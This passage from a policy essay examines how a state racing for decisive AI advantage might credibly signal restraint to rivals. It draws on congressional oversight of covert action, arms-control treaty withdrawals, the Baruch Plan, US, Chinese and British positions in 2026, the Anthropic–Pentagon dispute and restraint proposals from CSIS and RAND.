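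A president could also exploit the advantage through covert action, in which the government intends to hide its role. The president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may inform only eight senior members of Congress instead. The president can also delay notifying anyone in Congress, as long as notice comes "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed. Patell and Guest suggest replacing the phrase with a deadline and limiting how long a president can keep the full committees uninformed.

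Notifying more legislators would also make a surprise attack harder. Suppose each legislator who knew about a planned attack had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in time to warn B. With eight legislators, the chance of a leak would be 15 per cent, and with 40 it would be 55 per cent. Even 55 per cent is less than the five-in-six chance of failure needed to deter an aggressive government in the standard example. The same risk of leaks would also endanger legitimate operations.

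Some of these measures could alarm B by leading it to expect new weapons. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A will gain a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that an attack would prevent this and a 50 per cent chance that A is restrained. The chance that an attack would save B from exploitation is then 5 per cent. If a new oversight rule raised B's confidence in A's restraint to 55 per cent, this figure would fall to 4.5 per cent. But if the rule also raised B's estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage to 25 per cent, the figure would rise to 5.6 per cent.

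Patell and Guest think the benefits of changing the rules for secret programmes probably outweigh this risk, because a rule change is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. They are more cautious about amending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which rivals might take as a sign of a breakthrough. A government could reveal less by tightening oversight of all secret weapons, without singling out AI. It could also use routine business, such as a planned Pentagon committee on the future of AI, to restate its respect for other countries' sovereignty.

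### Changes of leader and treaty withdrawal

A new president could easily reverse most of these measures. Even when Congress passes a law, it cannot stop a later Congress from repealing it. Treaties add an international commitment, but presidents have withdrawn from them on their own authority.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is relevant because it restricted missile defences, which might one day help a state escape retaliation. It lasted through six presidencies before President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted about as long. The United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, so a change of leader was not the only cause. By contrast, President Obama never submitted the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and the United States left it less than three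 years later under the next president.

Three cases are too few to show how long such commitments usually last, especially since all three ended in withdrawal. They suggest that Senate approval may help a commitment outlast several presidents. But if members can leave a treaty with six months' notice, B has only six months to respond, and a state that became dominant in that time would have little to fear from B's response.

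The withdrawals had mixed consequences for later cooperation. Russia abandoned START II, an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons that had never taken effect, the day after the United States left the missile defence treaty. Yet the two presidents had signed a new treaty reducing nuclear forces three weeks earlier. Russia's longer-term response may have been more damaging. In 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade American defences and described them as an answer to the withdrawal. Leaving the Iran deal also weakened the United States' claim to use the deal's snapback clause. Both of these later harms came years after the decisions, and the prospect of them had not prevented either withdrawal.

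A commitment would be more secure if a foreign holder or an automatic device could penalise A without its current government's consent. Such arrangements are the hardest to get through a legislature, because lawmakers would have to give up the power to reverse their decision.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to give up a military monopoly. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission (Williams 2005). Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as the first formal US proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and inspect for violations, and no country could veto punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

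Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls to follow. Each government wanted the other to take the first step that would be hard to reverse. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 retelling, the Soviets would have received little more than a promise of eventual disarmament in return. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

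American conduct did little to reassure the Soviet Union. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, and President Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm. The UN commission approved the plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto could block it in the Security Council. The argument continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

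The Baruch Plan was a poor signal of restraint because even a government that never meant to disarm could have offered it. The United States would give up its nuclear weapons only in the last stage, and only if it judged that the earlier stages had worked. In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes can win broad support, though it may be "tenuous and cynical". They also found that secrecy can do harm and that policymakers tend to muddle through rather than follow a clear grand strategy.

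A could avoid some of the plan's weakness by making a deposit on the day inspections began, so that both sides took a risk at the same time. But A could still destroy a trained AI model in front of inspectors and keep a secret copy, just as the United States in 1946 could have destroyed every bomb and still known how to make more.

The Soviet Union could also refuse the plan and endure a few years of weakness until it had its own bomb, an option B may lack. American restraint during those years is not strong evidence of how a dominant state would behave, because the United States at first had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. The two countries signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons only in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. The preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published that year, presented the plan's failure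 as a lesson for the next round of talks.

Even so, the plan became official American policy, which would have seemed unthinkable a few years earlier. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* identifies two conditions that make such proposals possible: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of international crisis. It also notes that the world had already seen what nuclear weapons did to cities. Governments might have to decide about AI before they see any comparable demonstration.

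### Government positions in late 2026

In 2026, the US government tried to stay ahead in AI and avoid international rules. In February, according to Common Dreams, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this rejection as protecting national sovereignty over AI. A rival might believe that the US sincerely valued sovereignty and still doubt that it would respect other countries' sovereignty in a conflict.

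Fortune (2026) reports that in May President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead. On 2 June he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order under which AI companies could voluntarily share advanced cyber models with the government. It also directed officials to help government agencies and critical infrastructure operators use such models for defence. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained that the framework for reviewing the models was confidential. Rivals therefore knew that the government would get priority access to advanced models but could not read the terms.

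On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors and each make a board committee responsible for oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

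For the companies, the accord is a weak tied-hands commitment, since breaking it would harm their reputations. It does not limit how the government may use AI against other countries. Its controls are meant to stop models from behaving in unintended ways, which would reduce the risk of accidents but also make the models more dependable weapons. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said at the signing that the competition with China would have "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place. In July he had said that America's goal must be "to dominate the future", a remark quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He may have meant economic success, but a cautious Chinese official could not assume so.

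China, by contrast, publicly supports global governance of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. In November 2024 President Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements express concern about unequal access and loss of control but do not specify what guarantee China would want from a dominant United States.

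Chinese officials could doubt an American promise not to exploit powerful AI for the same reasons that many American officials and analysts doubt China's nuclear pledge. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but it could break that pledge without warning, and outsiders have no way to check it.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, report that the United States and China resumed talks on AI in May, but that neither was prepared to slow down and each feared that holding back would help the other. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart in July, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

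China Books Review's *Before parity* concludes from the nuclear age that Beijing will not discuss controls credibly until its capabilities match America's. If so, it would refuse to negotiate during the period when it most needed reassurance. The article proposes more modest steps in the meantime. The United States would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure and demand the same of China. Whenever a new model crossed a defined capability threshold, there would be a pause to let defences catch up, and China would promise equal restraint if one of its models overtook America's. A pledge that applies to whichever country is ahead is easier to defend as fair, but only the leading country would have something to give up at the time.

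Britain wants a wider agreement, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would aim for human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham did not think the world could wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

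The compact is mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, and none of its published aims would stop a government from using a well-controlled system against a rival. Its promise to keep AI away from "bad actors" could even worry a country that others describe that way. Its independent checks might still be useful, because inspectors who learned to examine AI developers for safety could later help verify promises of restraint. The G20 also includes China, Russia and the United States.

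### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If governments will not limit themselves, AI companies might try to limit them through contracts. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, when its AI was the most widely deployed at the Pentagon. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan 2026) recounts that the company rejected contract terms that it said would not prevent the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 28 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries.

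Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI says it also opposes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the deployment is classified, so independent observers cannot check whether its safeguards work. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the same day. In a lawsuit filed on 9 March, Anthropic called the government's label unlawful retaliation for protected speech and said the Pentagon had used "the very same tools" in the attack.

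Anthropic lost government business by refusing, but the government still had access to advanced AI. A company's restriction can bind a state only if other suppliers impose it too. If four companies could each do the work and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 24 per cent. It would be lower if the others had just seen the government punish the first company to refuse.

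The limits in dispute also differed from those B would want. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect foreigners, and a government could destroy another state without using fully autonomous weapons. Ryan recommends that legislators create independent technical bodies with security clearance to check that contractual safeguards work in classified systems. These bodies would mainly protect Americans, but they could also check a rule on foreign sovereignty if a contract contained one.

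### The case for restraint at CSIS and RAND

Two American policy institutes, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and RAND, published less demanding proposals for restraint in early 2026. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to economic strength. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, which still has its nuclear deterrent. They therefore recommend that the country invest in chips, energy and data centres at home, and suggest that it could rely less on punitive trade measures against China.

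This policy is easier to justify to American voters than a deposit, since it is meant to save money and increase growth. It might also leave fewer disputes in which A would be tempted to coerce B. But Lonergan and Jensen also favour regulating AI companies more lightly and replacing soldiers with machines. A United States that fought fewer wars while building powerful AI faster might look more dangerous to a rival that feared its future actions.

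*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr of RAND, comes closer to the restraint that B would need. It proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States use new AI capabilities in ways that show it does not intend to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that promises alone are too weak because the two countries trust each other too little, so he adds better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience against attacks and accidents.

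Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. In February, when his essay appeared, most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition the same way. By the end of November, the UK AI Security Institute judged that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Mazarr acknowledges that a single, profound threshold would change his analysis.

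Part of the plan would also make it harder for A to reassure B. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that a first strike can't destroy it. Hidden data centres would protect A from a preventive attack, but they would make it harder for B to check what A was building.

Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, avoid most of the political difficulty by asking for no concession. A government could adopt their "Rideout" strategy of resilience without slowing its own AI development, trusting China or persuading voters to trust it. But the strategy would not give B any new reason to trust the United States.

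A RAND study compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may rush ahead because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. In a 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them and therefore need the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest, who cite the essay, object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build trust. But a state would have to start building trust while it was still vulnerable, and in late 2026 the American government was promising voters that it would win the race.
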